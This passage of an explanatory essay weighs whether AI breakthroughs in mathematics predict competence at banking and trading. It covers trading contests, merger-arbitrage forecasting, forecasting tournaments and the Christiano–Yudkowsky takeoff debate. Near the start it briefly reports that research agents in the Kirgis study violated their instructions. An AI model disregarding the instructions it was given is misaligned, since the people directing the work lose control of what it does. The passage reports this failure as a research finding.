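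In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran the closest scientific counterpart to handing in work to a senior banker. They gave agents research questions from two unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, the AI conference, so the agents couldn't find the answers online or remember them from training. The researchers who wrote the submissions then reviewed the agents' papers. The agents managed the engineering, but the reviewers rejected both papers. The agents' failures included violating the instructions.

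Two papers are a small sample, and authors may prefer their own way of answering a question, much as bankers may prefer their own way of valuing a company. But the study avoids the difference in subject that complicates comparisons between mathematics and banking. AI research is technical, and models are very good at the code it requires. The agents still fell short when success depended on choosing what to investigate, following an open-ended brief and convincing an expert, all of which a junior banker also has to do.

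## Why beating the market is a different kind of difficulty

The second premise is that professional finance is easier than scientific discovery. That is plausible for finance exam questions, and possibly for the work of junior bankers. But trading has no fixed level of difficulty, because a trader's success depends on how good the other traders are.

### Difficulty that depends on rivals

Finding a profitable trade gets harder as other investors become more able. Suppose an investor works out that a retailer's shares are worth $50. If nobody else has noticed and the shares still cost $40, she can buy them and wait. If a hundred funds have reached the same conclusion, their buying has already pushed the price close to $50, and she earns almost nothing even though her valuation is just as accurate. A theorem, by contrast, is no harder to prove when other mathematicians become more able, because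 the steps of the proof stay the same even if someone else proves it first and gets the credit.

In the item response formula, a theorem's difficulty *b* is fixed, but in trading *b* is the average ability of the other traders. Suppose a system has an ability of 2, *b* starts at 1 in both cases and the discrimination is 1.5. The system's chance of success is then 82 per cent at either task. If every trader, including this system, gains two points of ability, the system's chance of proving the theorem rises to 99 per cent, but its chance of trading successfully stays at 82 per cent because *b* has also risen by two points.

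AI is already adding rivals. WorldQuant, a hedge fund, runs a yearly contest in building mathematical models that forecast prices. *AI use lifts participation in WorldQuant contest* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that about 156,000 people signed up in 2026, up from roughly 80,000 in 2025, and that the fund credits AI tools with helping more students take part. Although trading models became easier to build, the contest did not become easier to win, because entrants faced more competitors.

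In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained why such competition never removes all the profit. Their argument starts by supposing that share prices already reflect everything anyone could find out:

1. An investor who pays for research then learns nothing that the price doesn't already show her.
2. She earns no more than an investor who does no research, so she is worse off by the cost of the research.
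3. Investors therefore stop paying for research.
4. Prices no longer reflect the missing information, and the first investor to resume research can make a large profit.

So prices can't reflect everything as long as information costs something. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, random trading, such as sales by people who need cash for a house, hides part of what informed investors know. Investors take up research until its benefit just covers its cost. When some of them do research and others don't, the market settles where

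V(price) / V(research) = exp(2ρ*c*)

V(price) is the variance (a measure of uncertainty) of a share's future value for someone who sees only its price. V(research) is the variance for someone who has also done the research, *c* is what the research costs, and ρ (rho) is how strongly investors dislike risk. If ρ*c* is 0.05, an investor who hasn't done the research faces about 10.5 per cent more variance than one who has. If AI cuts the cost of research by 80 per cent, the difference shrinks to about 2 per cent.

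Cheaper research should therefore make prices more accurate and leave each researcher with a smaller advantage. A fund might still profit from a model that its rivals lack, but it probably wouldn't profit for long from one that anybody can rent.

### Learning from noisy results

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was known for documenting errors of judgement, and Gary Klein for studying the skilled intuition of firefighters and nurses. In 2009 they jointly described two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The signs an expert can see must have stable links to what happens next, and the expert must have had enough practice, with clear feedback, to learn those links. A nurse in a ward for newborns sees many infants and soon finds out which of them had an infection, whereas someone who picks shares sees weak signs whose meaning shifts, and gets results that reflect luck as well as skill.

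Developers face the same problem when they train a model to trade. Suppose a certain kind of trade makes money 52 per cent of the time. Distinguishing that from a coin flip takes about 2,500 independent trades, if the difference has to be twice its standard error, whereas a developer can find out whether a proof is correct by checking it once in Lean. Other traders may also discover the pattern and trade on it until it stops being profitable, before the 2,500 trades are complete.

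But Kahneman and Klein also noted that statistical formulas often do better than people where the links between cues and outcomes are weak, because formulas treat the same cues the same way every time. An AI can also study far more cases than a person, without lapses in attention. Noisy feedback makes trading hard for both people and machines, but it may favour machines if there is still a pattern to find.

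### Alpha Arena and similar contests

The best-known public test of AI traders is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1. Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes a season in which eight leading models traded American technology stocks in four two-week contests, with $10,000 per model in each. In one contest the models traded on a range of signals, in another they were told to act defensively, in another they could see how their rivals were doing, and in another they traded with high leverage (borrowed money). Together the accounts lost about a third of their capital, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable.

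One model earned most of the profits. Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder, announced in December 2025 that xAI's Grok 4.20 had gained 12 per cent on average and made money in all four contests, according to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*. The other seven models therefore made a profit in only two of 28 attempts and must have lost about 40 per cent of their money on average.

Strong competition doesn't explain losses that large. If prices already reflected all available information, a trader who picked shares at random would roughly match the market before costs. Losing money quickly takes leverage, high trading costs, bad luck or a mix of these. In the contest where the models could see their rivals' performance, Grok made 158 trades and Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418. If each trade involved $5,000 of shares and cost 0.05 per cent in fees and unfavourable prices, Grok's trades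 would have cost $395 and Qwen's $3,545, more than a third of its starting money. Azhang told Bloomberg that the models mistime their trades, get the size of their positions wrong and trade too often. An employer would object to those habits in a junior trader however strong the competition was.

An earlier season, in which six models traded cryptocurrencies, ended in November 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists final balances ranging from $12,231 for Qwen3 Max to $4,126 for GPT-5, with Grok in fifth place. In the next season, a new version of Grok came first and GPT-5.1 came second. A change in luck explains the new order at least as well as the possibility that developers greatly improved both models within weeks.

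Other contests have had similar results. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 market-related arenas and found that every one had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. Having one profitable model in an arena is very weak evidence of skill, because if eight models each had an independent 50 per cent chance of a profit, at least one would make money 99.6 per cent of the time. The median result is more informative, though making a profit isn't the same as beating the market, since almost anyone who holds shares in a rising market makes money.

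Models have done no better at betting on football. In a test called KellyBench, the start-up General Reasoning gave eight AI systems detailed team statistics and had them bet on a re-creation of the Premier League's 2023–24 season. Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) reports that the models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all lost money. Claude Opus 4.6 lost the least, 11 per cent on average, and Grok 4.20, the winner at Alpha Arena, went bankrupt. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka bahiste çuvalladı* adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro made 34 per cent in its first run and lost everything in its second, so the first run alone would have given a misleading impression of its skill.

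None of these results covers the models of autumn 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so we don't know how they would trade in such a contest. In May, Nof1 was preparing another season in which models could search the web, think for longer and take several steps. But Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), published on 27 November, still reports only two.

### How little two weeks can prove

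Investors often measure a trader's skill by the Sharpe ratio, which is the yearly return above the risk-free rate (roughly what a short-term government bond pays) divided by the volatility of that return. A trader who earns 10 per cent a year above the risk-free rate, with a volatility of 10 per cent, has a ratio of 1, which few traders sustain for long.

After *T* years, the trader's average yearly return has a standard error equal to the volatility divided by √*T*. The t-statistic is the average return divided by its standard error, and researchers usually want it to reach about 2 before they rule out luck. Its expected value is therefore roughly

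*t* = Sharpe ratio × √*T*

Two weeks are 2/52 of a year, and the square root of that is about 0.2. So a strong trader with a ratio of 1 can expect a t-statistic of about 0.2 after a two-week contest, and needs four years to expect 2. Even after four years, luck will leave about half of such traders below 2. A trader with a ratio of 0.5, which is still respectable, needs 16 years.

Over two weeks, the strong trader expects to gain about 0.4 per cent above the risk-free rate, but her returns ordinarily fluctuate by about 2 per cent. She therefore has a 42 per cent chance of falling behind the risk-free rate. A rival with no skill and the same volatility has about a 45 per cent chance of finishing ahead of her. Running four contests with eight models helps less than it seems, because the models traded the same few stocks in the same market.

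A trading contest reveals models' habits much sooner than their skill, which would take four years of data to measure. One model traded nine times as often as another under the same instructions, and models differed in whether they bet on rising or falling prices. Azhang found that in the latest run Claude mostly bet on rises, Gemini readily bet on falls and Qwen took large risks with borrowed money. These habits are better evidence about the models than their rankings in the contest.

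### Tests on past prices

Developers of ordinary trading programs avoid the long wait by testing them on old prices, which is called backtesting. This works badly for language models because their training data includes what happened next, a problem researchers call look-ahead bias. A model asked in 2026 how it would have traded in early 2020 has been trained on accounts of share prices crashing as the pandemic spread and recovering within months. If it sells airline shares in February, those accounts may be the cause, whatever reasons it gives. Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't solve the problem, because neither the model nor its developer can identify which of its answers those events influenced.

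One remedy is to hide which shares the model is trading. Klement on Investing's *AI cannot pick stocks* describes a Tsinghua University study in which ten models traded Chinese shares with all identifying information removed. The article says the test ran from the start of 2024 to April 2026, but also calls it a 16-month test. Qwen 3.6 Plus returned 85.3 per cent, against 36.9 per cent for the index of large Chinese companies, and five of the ten models beat that index.

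The researchers then subtracted the returns each model had earned from favouring broad types of share, such as those of small companies or those that had recently risen. The remainder, called alpha, measures skill at choosing between shares of the same type. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest alpha, at 0.2 per cent over the whole test, and every other model's was negative. So the models that beat the index did it by favouring types of share that happened to do well. That could be skill at choosing types, but one period in one country's market is too little evidence to establish it. Hiding the names also prevented the models from using legitimate knowledge about the companies and their industries.

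A cleaner remedy is to test a model only on events that happened after its training data ended. This rules out the newest models, whose data run almost to the present.

### An AI that beat market odds on mergers

The strongest published evidence for AI in trading comes from a test of that kind. *Citadel Securities, Two Sigma and Bridgewater Detail AI Use Cases* (Robinson, 2026) lists an earlier article about Balyasny, a large hedge fund, headlined "Balyasny's AI Beat Market Odds on Merger Deals". *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (Jajal, Mucha and colleagues, 2026) is the researchers' own account of the test.

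When one company offers to buy another, the target's shares usually rise to just below the offer price. Investors in merger arbitrage buy them and earn the difference if the deal closes, but lose much more if it collapses. The price therefore implies a probability:

*p* = (current price − price if the deal fails) / (offer price − price if the deal fails)

If the offer is $50, the shares would fall back to $35 without it and they now trade at $47, the implied probability is 12/15, or 80 per cent. (The researchers also adjust for interest and for movements in the wider market.)

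Jajal and colleagues built twelve research agents that read merger agreements, shareholder lists and regulatory filings. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had trained on 1,244 earlier deals, then turned the agents' notes into probabilities. Its training data included explanations that a stronger model wrote after the outcome was known, but these could cite only facts available at the time of the forecast. The test used 404 large deals in 42 countries, all announced from February 2025 onwards, and only models whose training data ended before then.

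The table shows Brier scores, which are the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. Failed and successful deals have equal total weight. Someone who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Trained GPT-4o | 0.151 |
| Statistical model using the price and 26 features of the deal | 0.186 |
| Market odds, adjusted using earlier deals | 0.199 |
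| GPT-4o without the training | 0.201 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.231 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.259 |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro are far better at science than GPT-4o, but with the same notes they forecast these deals less well. When the question was only whether a deal would close as announced, GPT-5.1 and the untrained GPT-4o were about level. The untrained models separated risky deals from safe ones better than market prices did, but their probabilities were badly off. Training on past deals mostly corrected the probabilities. As at Bridgewater, training on examples from the job helped more than using a newer model.

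Missing information caused most of the remaining errors. When the researchers had GPT-5 classify the 100 worst forecasts, it attributed 60 to missing or outdated facts and 20 to facts the forecasting model had but underweighted. In one case the model put the chance of success at 81 per cent because it had no information that a hostile shareholder owned more than 30 per cent of the target.

Merger arbitrage also meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions better than most trading. Each deal has a definite outcome, usually within a year, and hundreds of earlier deals resemble it. But forecasting deals more accurately than the odds implied by prices doesn't establish that the system can beat the market. The researchers had to estimate what the shares would be worth if the deal failed, and errors in that estimate make the market's odds look less accurate than they are. They also report no trading profits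 after costs and intend the system to help human investors decide. If many funds adopted it, the gap between price and offer would reflect its forecasts, and the advantage would shrink.

### Forecasting tournaments

AI has made faster progress at forecasting in general. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a seasonal cup with questions about topics such as the price of oil or the spread of a virus. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. His AI beat entries from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

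de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, gives a participant's view. He is a forecaster who works with Preseen, one of those start-ups, and a year earlier he had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best people. He changed his mind partly because models had begun to solve open mathematical problems, which makes him an example of someone who reasons from science to other work. He also mentions a more specific reason. In half an hour a model can do research that would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Even so, he regards the cups as closer to exhibition matches than strict contests.

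Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison between professional forecasters and AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to rule out chance. Their lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Professionals still took the top four individual places, but as a team the best bots now seem about level with them.

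Some questions remain harder for AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that models tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the risk of a stock market crash. Investors often ask such questions.

Matching good forecasters doesn't guarantee a profit either. Metaculus scores a forecast by how close it comes to the truth, but a bettor has to be closer than the price, which already combines other people's forecasts. Some AI developers say they have managed that too. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, whose bot competed in the cup, had gained 6 per cent since June on $100,000 placed on the betting exchange Kalshi, and that a developer at Preseen had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who claimed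 to be beating the stock market by 25 per cent. Alexander believed him but noted that it could be luck.

In the Preseen result, a developer multiplied his stake by about 55,000. In a fair game, a gambler who bets until he has either made that gain or lost everything succeeds about once in 55,000 tries. If a million people tried it, about 18 would succeed without any skill. Few people bet so recklessly, and the developer had built a forecasting system first, so skill is a reasonable explanation. But reporters noticed him because he had won. Kalshi is also much easier to beat than the market for large American shares. His co-founder expects that to change, and told The Straits Times (*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*) that AI systems will soon dominate such exchanges, leaving little for ordinary bettors.

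### Most professionals fail too

William Sharpe pointed out in 1991 that active and passive investors together make up the market. Passive investors earn the market's return before costs, so active investors as a group must earn the same before costs and less than the market after them. An AI as able as the average professional fund manager would therefore lag the index, as would many brilliant people. Quantitative funds hire scientists for good reasons, but scientific talent does not rule out large losses. Robert Merton, the Nobel laureate who reported the optimism about software analysts, was a partner in Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that lost more than $4 billion in 1998.

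Failure to beat the market is therefore very weak evidence about general ability. Suppose 10 per cent of exceptionally able investors and 5 per cent of ordinary ones beat the index over twenty years. Then 90 per cent of the first group and 95 per cent of the second fail, so knowing that someone failed barely helps to identify their group. Lasting success would be better evidence because it is twice as common in the first group, but it would also be harder to hear about. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, warns in Bloomberg that when AI trading strategies start working, "you will not hear about it for a while". Funds have reason to keep profitable strategies secret because others could copy them, whereas laboratories benefit from announcing proofs.

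How a model fails can be more revealing than whether it beats the market. A model that trades excessively or borrows recklessly isn't ready to manage money without supervision. But most jobs in finance don't require beating the market. An analyst can be useful by getting the accounts right, and most fund managers keep their jobs for years while trailing the index, so an AI could replace one without beating it.

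## How much a scientific breakthrough should change a forecast about finance

A forecaster can accept that today's models fall short at banking and still expect them to catch up soon, because they think AI takes over easy work before hard work. On that view, the Riemann proof suggests that competence in finance is overdue. Whether that is reasonable depends on why AI would take over easy work first and how often it has done so.

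### Why worse versions usually come first

The best-known argument that AI will arrive in an orderly way comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. A slightly worse version of a valuable thing is usually easier to build than the thing itself.
2. If many people are trying to build it and the worse version is almost as valuable, somebody builds the worse version first.
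3. AI slightly worse than the kind that would transform the world would still be enormously valuable, and many companies want to build it.
4. So AI will have large effects on the economy before it has overwhelming ones.

Christiano turned the conclusion into a forecast that world output will double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3 per cent now. Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, reports that Christiano still saw about a one-in-three chance of a faster change.

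Within a single field, the argument has held up well. Models won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, then disproved an Erdős conjecture, and the Riemann proof came after that. In banking, scores on BankerToolBench have risen from one generation of models to the next. But a spreadsheet agent is not a less capable theorem prover, so the four steps don't settle whether competence at spreadsheets or at proofs comes first.

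Financial incentives might determine which work AI automates first. Christiano expects steady progress where many people compete to improve something, and sudden jumps where few do. Banks pay far more for analysis than anyone pays for theorems, so on that reasoning developers should have automated the profitable work first. In another exchange in 2021, Christiano included most work in finance and loan origination among the things he expected AI to take over along the way. He gave no date, so the prediction hasn't failed, but AI proved famous theorems first.

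AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, searched the history of technology for sudden jumps and found ten large, well-documented ones among 38 trends. It had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so this rate isn't typical. Most of the jumps were in features that made up only a small part of a technology's value. For example, the Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells 40 kilometres up, about six times the previous record, but historians don't generally count it as a military success. A famous proof may be a similar jump, since it has little direct commercial value.

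### Yudkowsky's replies

In September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in an online chat, and Christiano then joined the chat. They disagreed mainly about whether gradual progress in technology produces gradual effects (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

Yudkowsky argues that a system can have 95 per cent of the technology and far less than 10 per cent of the effect. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but never got a tenth of the way to the Moon, and an earlier currency had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas but handled less than a tenth of its transactions. Christiano had already answered the chimpanzee example in his essay. He argued that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so a small change could improve it enormously. AI companies do select for usefulness, so they should find such changes early.

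Gradual progress can have a fairly abrupt effect in banking. Suppose a merger model has 150 steps, errors are independent, and an agent's error rate per step halves every year, from 2 per cent to 1, 0.5 and then 0.25 per cent. The share of flawless models would rise from 5 per cent to 22, 47 and then 69 per cent. A bank that can use only flawless work would see little benefit in the first year and a great deal by the fourth. This supports Yudkowsky's point about effects, but Christiano could reply that anyone tracking the error rate would have seen the change coming.

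Yudkowsky also compares self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, but grows about 22,000-fold in 10,000 generations if each is 1.001 times as large. On this view, a slightly worse design can produce a far worse result.

His reply about regulation matters most for finance. He says researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and the remaining time goes to getting permission to sell it. Regulators and institutions may also keep weaker AI out of ordinary work, but a laboratory's prototype doesn't need approval to do science. He therefore expected prototypes to be much more advanced than any commercial product. If he is right, AI can make a scientific breakthrough before it does easier professional work, even when it is technically capable of both.

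### Which predictions have held up

The two men struggled to find predictions on which they disagreed, but their statements from 2021 allow some comparison with events.

| Subject | Christiano | Yudkowsky | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI coding tools | Revenue below $10 million a year at first, then doubling yearly | Neither stagnation for five years nor sudden wide adoption would surprise him | Much faster growth than Christiano suggested |
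| Investment | Rapid growth, eventually into the trillions | Trillions seemed nearly impossible on his view | Meta alone plans to spend at least $135 billion this year |
| Nvidia, the chip maker | Would lose its large profit margin and fall behind other AI-related shares | No prediction | Became the world's most valuable company in 2024 |
| Self-driving cars | In wide use before world-changing AI | Approval might come only after the world had ended | Driverless taxis in several cities |
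| World economy | A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling | No four-year doubling first | Neither has happened |

Christiano's forecast has held so far for investment but not for Nvidia. He was right that coding tools would keep getting more useful, but he underestimated how much money they would make. Revenue of $10 million in 2021 that doubled every year would have reached $160 million in 2025. In November 2025, the maker of Cursor, one of several popular coding tools, reported annualised revenue of more than $1 billion.

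Yudkowsky's statements are harder to score because they allowed for many outcomes. Christiano complained that someone who says "who knows, could be anything" should be surprised each time the boring thing happens. In a later chat, Yudkowsky made one of his firmer predictions, that AI would take less and less time to go from barely managing a task to surpassing the best people. Mathematics fits this fairly well, since only 16 months separated the Olympiad golds from the Riemann proof. But Christiano had also expected such progress to take years rather than decades.

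Christiano said that some signs would make him think Yudkowsky was right, such as AI that looks very smart but adds little value, or slow growth of the AI industry as a whole. Comparing the Riemann proof with the banking scores might suggest that the first sign has appeared, though customers evidently find AI valuable for coding. The second plainly hasn't appeared. The record does not show that AI always succeeds at science before profitable work, or always after it.

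### What a bet on the Olympiad was worth

Christiano and Yudkowsky made one clear bet, which shows how to decide in advance what a mathematical success would mean. Each gave a probability that an AI would win gold at an International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put his at 8 per cent and treated Yudkowsky's as 16 per cent.

Christiano also wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to perhaps 40 per cent, and of a sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. In odds, the first change is from 1:3 to 2:3, so he was treating a gold medal as about twice as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 as if it wasn't. That is a large update for a school mathematics contest. But he also listed questions on which a gold medal would provide little evidence, including whether progress is continuous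 in crowded fields. Developers had invested little in theorem proving, so a jump there would be little evidence of what to expect in fields that attract more money. By the same reasoning, it would be little evidence of what to expect in finance.

Systems from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that the public prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* should resolve to yes. Even this simple question needed clarifying, and Christiano explains on the market's page that some earlier statements had referred to the end of 2025, whereas he had meant an AI built before the contest.

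Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) concluded that the gold-medal results revealed little about AI progress. The five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything a system had solved. Christiano's judgement can also be right, because he made it in 2022, before three more years of progress. A well-informed forecaster should already have made most of the update by the time of the contest.

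If a forecaster gives an event probability *q*, seeing it happen can raise another of their forecasts from *p* to at most *p*/*q*. In early 2022, Christiano put the probability of a gold medal at 8 per cent, so this limit hardly constrained how much a medal could raise his other forecasts. After OpenAI's announcement, the market probability was 93 per cent, so official confirmation could have raised a forecast of 25 per cent to at most 27 per cent.

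How much a breakthrough should change the forecast also depends on how the developer achieved it. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the most impressive part of OpenAI's result is the company's claim that it used only general-purpose techniques and no model built for the Olympiad. If the claim is true, the result is better evidence about performance in other fields than the same score from a specialised prover would be.

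### Automating science, or automating everything

Two well-known forecasting frameworks make related assumptions about the order in which AI gains abilities. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed forecasting PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". He meant AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA need not be a single system or do everything people can. Karnofsky chose it partly because he thought something narrower than general human-level AI would be enough to transform the world.

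PASTA could therefore arrive before AI can do every banker's job. But it requires much more than proving theorems. It also involves choosing research questions, designing experiments, ordering equipment, reconciling conflicting results and persuading others to act on them. Much of this resembles office work, so the arrival of PASTA would be far better evidence about AI's competence in finance than a proof is. It would also give finance firms an enormous supply of automated engineers.

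Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked in 2023 how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to 100 per cent, with tasks weighted by economic value. He measured the distance in effective compute, which combines the computing used in training with improvements in algorithms, and divided it by the yearly growth in effective compute to get the time. His tentative estimates were as follows.

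| Scenario | Gap between 20% and 100%, in factors of ten | Growth per year, in factors of ten | Time to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1 | 2 | About half a year |
| Median | 3.5 | 1.3 | About 3 years |
| Conservative | 8 | 0.5 | About 16 years |

Unlike the order-of-arrival argument, the framework gives an estimate of the delay between a scientific breakthrough and competence at finance. Suppose that AI needs 30 times as much effective compute to do a junior banker's work as to prove a famous theorem. Effective compute would take nine months to grow by that much, about 1.5 orders of magnitude, at the aggressive rate, a little over a year at the median rate and three years at the conservative rate. The figure of 30 is invented, and it assumes that banking is harder for AI than proving the theorem.

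Davidson's framework also depends on a version of the first premise, since it places every task on one scale of training requirements. The Bridgewater experiment suggests that such a scale can miss a task's need for information that firms hold. The open model improved by learning from the investors' own labels, which more compute alone would not have supplied. If a lack of such information slows AI's progress in finance, the length of the delay depends partly on when firms agree to share it.

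### The order experts expected

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do particular tasks, and received answers from 352 researchers in 2016 and 2,778 in 2023. These answers can be used to test whether the difficulty of a task for humans predicts when machines will be able to do it. The table shows the median estimate of how long it will take machines to have a 50% chance of succeeding at each task, and the year that implies.

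| Task | 2016 survey | 2023 survey | By late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone banking, as well as human operators | About 8 years (2024) | Within 10 years | Banks use AI for some calls, but its equality with staff is unproven |
| Matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | About 34 years (2050) | Within 10 years | Done in 2025, by developers' accounts |
| Proving theorems fit for top journals | About 43 years (2059) | 22 years (2045) | Done in part |
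| Solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Not asked | 27 years (2050) | Done, with a mathematician's help |

Experts expected AI to master easier tasks before harder ones, as ranked by human difficulty. In 2016, they expected AI to handle phone banking about 35 years before research mathematics, and seven years later they still put theorems and famous problems last among all the individual tasks. The Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, was proved about three years after the second survey, rather than the 27 years experts had forecast.

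AI has not completed all the mathematical tasks under the strictest reading of the survey. The survey's criterion was AI that routinely and autonomously proves publishable theorems, including choosing what to prove, but people posed most of the problems that models solved in 2026. Alpöge also steered Claude for six weeks. The Erdős unit distance result is a clearer example of autonomous work on an old problem, although people chose that problem too.

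Phone banking is harder to judge. The survey's description required the AI to handle one-off requests, such as ordering a replacement card or explaining part of a bank's website, without annoying customers more than human operators do. Today's models can probably manage many such calls. But after introducing an AI voice bot, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia planned to cut 45 customer service jobs, then reversed the plan in 2025 and admitted that it still needed the staff. This case involves one bank and an older system, so it doesn't establish what the best models can do now.

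The rule failed mainly because AI succeeded at mathematics earlier than the experts predicted. Their forecasts were decades too late for famous mathematical problems and perhaps roughly right, or a little early, for phone banking. Someone who moved every other forecast 24 years earlier to match the error in mathematics would have concluded that AI had mastered phone banking by 2009, years before the first of these surveys. The surprise in mathematics should have changed forecasts a lot for similar work, such as formal verification of software, and less for customer service.

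The surveys also show how much a forecast about jobs can depend on its wording. In 2023 the researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2116 as the date for an even chance, 69 years later, although the two questions are closely related.

### Building a finance system through AI research

A scientific breakthrough could also lead to competence in finance indirectly. A system that can do AI research could build another system that is good at finance, even if it isn't good at finance itself. This argument is fairly strong, since many of AI's gains in finance so far came from ordinary AI engineering, such as better tools and training on past cases.

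An automated researcher would still need things that it couldn't write for itself:

- private data, such as old deal files, emails and the decisions of experienced investors
- feedback, from experts who can grade a valuation or from markets, where skill can take years to show
- access to client accounts and internal systems, along with someone's permission to act on them

The need for data and expert grades limits how much AI can speed up building a finance system. Suppose the project takes six months of engineering and six months of collecting data and grades. If AI makes the engineering ten times faster, the project takes 6.6 months instead of 12. Even if the engineering took no time, the project would still take six months.

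Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether AI would count as having doubled the speed of research if human journal editors stayed as slow as before. Christiano answered that he meant the improvement in overall output, after accounting for whatever bottlenecks exist in practice. Banks have similar bottlenecks, such as compliance officers and clients.

Spending more money can ease some of these limits. At the rate of the BankerToolBench project, 10,000 graded assignments would take bankers about 570,000 hours. A thousand bankers could finish in roughly 14 weeks of full-time work, which is expensive but affordable for a large AI company. Asking experts to check only disputed labels, as the Bridgewater researchers did, would also save time. An AI researcher might find even better methods, or invent practice deals realistic enough to learn from.

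So far, the evidence supports only part of the indirect route. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents could do the engineering but could not produce research that the original researchers would accept. People designed the training that improved small models on BankerToolBench. Nobody appears to have published an example of an AI that designed and trained, by itself, a finance system better than one people had built. Such a result would be much more relevant to a forecast about finance than another mathematical proof, especially if the AI had also found its own data.

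### A worked example of updating

Bayes' rule shows how far evidence should move a forecast. In an example with invented probabilities, a forecaster starts with a 30 per cent chance that some model will complete at least half of a fixed set of banking tasks to an acceptable standard within a year. She then learns that an AI has proved an important new theorem.

She needs two likelihoods. One is the chance of seeing such a theorem if models are going to pass the banking test, which she puts at 0.8. The other is the chance of seeing it if they aren't, which she puts at 0.6. Her new forecast is

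(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.24/0.66

or about 36 per cent. The theorem moves her forecast by only six points, however famous it is, because she would probably have seen one even if banking was going to lag.

Suppose instead she learns that models' scores on long office tasks have jumped. She thinks this has a probability of 0.7 if models are going to pass the banking test and 0.2 if they aren't. The same formula gives a probability of 0.21/0.35, or 60 per cent, that they will pass. The table also shows what she should conclude if she looks for each event and it doesn't happen.

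| Evidence | Likelihood if models will pass | Likelihood if they won't | Ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New theorem | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 36% |
| No new theorem | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 18% |
| Jump on long office tasks | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 60% |
| No jump on long office tasks | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 14% |

Under these numbers, the forecaster had given a theorem a 66 per cent chance, so its arrival was less informative than its absence would have been.

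If both good events happen, multiplying the ratios gives a forecast of about 67 per cent. That figure is correct only if the events are independent once we know whether models will pass the banking test. They probably aren't, because the same new model may produce both the theorem and the better office scores. A further theorem from that model should move the forecast even less, so OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs does not provide 700 independent pieces of evidence about banking.

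How a theorem was proved can also change the likelihoods. If the proof came from a program that can only write proofs, the two likelihoods might be equal, and the forecast should stay at 30 per cent. If a general model that customers can already use proved the theorem in a single attempt, the likelihood ratio might be 2, and the forecast would rise to 46 per cent.

### Estimating the likelihoods from past releases

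A forecaster could base the likelihoods partly on past model releases. For each major release, she would record whether the developer had announced a notable scientific result, whether scores on long office tasks had jumped, and whether a model passed a chosen finance threshold within the following year. She should set the definitions first, for example by counting a jump only if the share of acceptable work at least doubles. Otherwise, she might call an event a jump because she knows what followed.

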